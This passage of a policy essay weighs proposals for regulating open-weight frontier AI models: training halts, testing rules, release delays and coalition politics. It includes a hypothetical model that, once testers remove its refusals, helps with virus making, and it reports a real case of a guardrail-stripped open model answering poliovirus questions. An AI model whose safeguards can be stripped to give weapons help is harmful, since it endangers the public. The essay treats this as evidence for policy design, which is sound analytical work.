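A proposal from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team comes closer to a middle position. The United States and China would lead an agreement to restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe applications. The training limits would apply to open and closed developers alike.

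One middle position would even use open weights to slow AI development. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, proposes requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. This would presumably slow the race by making frontier models less profitable, because competitors could copy them. But the requirement would not cover models kept for internal use, so a company could respond by keeping its best systems to itself.

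A halt at the frontier could win over academics and developers who fear the largest companies more than they fear regulation. It would offer nothing to most libertarians, and EFF's view would depend on how the halt was enforced. People who worry mainly about terrorism could fairly object that it doesn't address that danger.

Supporters of a halt also need to plan for open models catching up. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that the closed companies' lead of about six months would give time to prepare for a dangerous open model. That lead would disappear if the leading companies stopped and others could train up to the same limit. Governments would then have to set the limit at a level they were willing to see published, or decide what to do about open weights after all.

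### A model that fails a biology test

Suppose an American company wants to publish a frontier model. Testers remove its refusals and find that it gives an untrained person serious help in making a dangerous virus. The company's hosted version reliably refuses the same requests.

A model would have to do more than give an alarming reply to fail a test. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI took a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed and asked it how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the guardrails were gone but not that the answer would have worked. A convincing test would compare what people can do with and without the model.

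The table shows what each proposal would do by itself. The last two columns are inferences from the groups' positions on other rules, since none of the groups has commented on this case.

| Proposal | What happens to the weights | Probably satisfied | Probably opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket opposition | The company may not publish, and could not have done so if the model had passed | Strict safety advocates | Most of all four groups |
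| Equal testing with a ban on failures | The company may not publish but can sell the hosted version | Many academics, perhaps the ACLU | Many developers, libertarian think tanks |
| Tiered release | Vetted researchers use a sandbox, or nobody outside gets access | Academics in approved programmes | Start-ups and volunteers |
| Fixed delay | The company publishes when the period ends | Developers, perhaps EFF | Safety advocates |
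| Supervised research access | The company keeps a copy open to researchers but may still publish | Academics | Safety advocates, unless another rule blocks publication |
| Public support | The company loses the payment but may publish | Developers | Safety advocates |
| Limits on frontier development | The company may publish if the training run was lawful | Developers | People who fear bioterrorism |

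Only equal testing, tiered release and blanket opposition would keep these weights off the internet. The proposals open developers would accept most easily all leave the decision to the company, though a careful company might well hold the model back without being told to.

A coalition should still find this case easier than most. CDT and EFF have both left room for narrow rules backed by evidence, and a well-run test would provide that evidence. The Reason Foundation said in 2024 that it saw no evidence of risks from open models beyond those of closed ones, but in this case the open version helps with requests that the closed one refuses. The foundation might still oppose a ban, but it would need a different argument. Many developers would probably accept that this model should stay private, but would then ask which model would fail next.

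### When most frontier models fail

The weakness of every conditional proposal is that if the test is about what a model can do and models keep improving, all new frontier models will eventually fail it. Häggström (2023) posted a prediction that a serious safety regime would "automatically be a de facto ban on sufficiently capable open source frontier models", because people can undo any safety training.

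The lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of when the condition would become a ban on open frontier models. If closed models cross a fixed danger threshold in January and open ones follow four to seven months later, the ban would begin between May and August. Anthropic issued its warning about Opus 4 in May 2025, so by the same arithmetic the condition would have stopped such releases by the end of that year. This assumes that weapons skills spread at the same pace as general ability and that officials would have been as cautious as Anthropic.

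A sponsor could avoid this by measuring only the danger a model adds to what is already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Open developers and CDT would like that, but every careless release anywhere in the world would then raise the level of danger the law allows.

Removing the dangerous ability is a better compromise where it works. Few customers need a model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious, so a developer could filter that material from the training data and still have a frontier model for most purposes. Hacking is probably different, because finding flaws is part of writing good software, and removing one skill would damage the other. A ban on releases that fail a biology test might therefore still allow open frontier models, while a similar ban for hacking could block almost all of them. A fixed delay before release suits hacking better, because defenders can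 use the time to prepare.

Lawmakers could also raise the threshold as defences improve. For example, if every synthetic DNA company screened its orders, a model's advice on building a virus would be less useful to an amateur. In 2024, NTIA proposed a similar process in which officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and only then decide whether to change policy.

None of this guarantees that some open frontier models will always pass. Before introducing a bill, a sponsor could at least run the proposed tests on current models and publish the results. If nearly all the models failed, opponents would be right to call the bill a ban. Allies who had joined because it was "conditional" would probably leave the first time officials enforced it, and would be harder to win back.

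### Large coalitions and small ones

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who softened towards SB 1047 after its amendments, thinks the problem goes beyond the wording of bills. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that AI intellectuals around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, or roughly from looking for rules their opponents could also accept to helping a trusted few win first.

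His essay answers Scott Alexander's post arguing against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he called plan C. Under that plan, safety-minded companies would widen their lead, pause together when AI was about to become dangerously powerful, work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

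Buterin thinks this is functionally the same as the cruder nationalist wish to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. Against it, he cites Alexander's own writing from the 2010s, which praised methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. A race to build the strongest AI rewards whoever is fastest, whether or not they are right. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also fears that several companies following the plan would come to see one another as threats.

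*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice has always been a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. The two men therefore disagree mostly about what to do if a broad agreement fails.

Buterin sympathises with open-weight developers, in China and elsewhere, but in the last part of his essay he asks how he would pursue AI safety if he kept the same ethics but expected superintelligence sooner and opposed open weights more strongly. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports one idea that fits this question, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. It also reports that he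 wants cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

Splitting a model's weights between rival countries would answer the complaint that closing models gives power to their owners. But start-ups still couldn't run the model privately, and it might be slow because its calculations would have to pass between countries. The rival governments would also have to cooperate every time anyone used it. The underlying principle is easier to apply than splitting weights. Someone who wants open developers to give up control over publication can ask closed companies to give up something comparable, such as the right to choose their own inspectors.

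A large coalition formed in November 2026 around a complaint about one company, and the reported complaints do not concern open weights. The Next Web reported on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than a thousand signers within a week, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists.

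The Center's lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, so the dispute over that bill evidently does not stop every accelerationist from signing a statement with its sponsors. But the signers did not have to agree on much. A safety researcher could sign because Anthropic was moving too fast, and an accelerationist because the company's warnings looked self-serving. To support the same law, they would have to agree on what Anthropic and everyone else should do instead.
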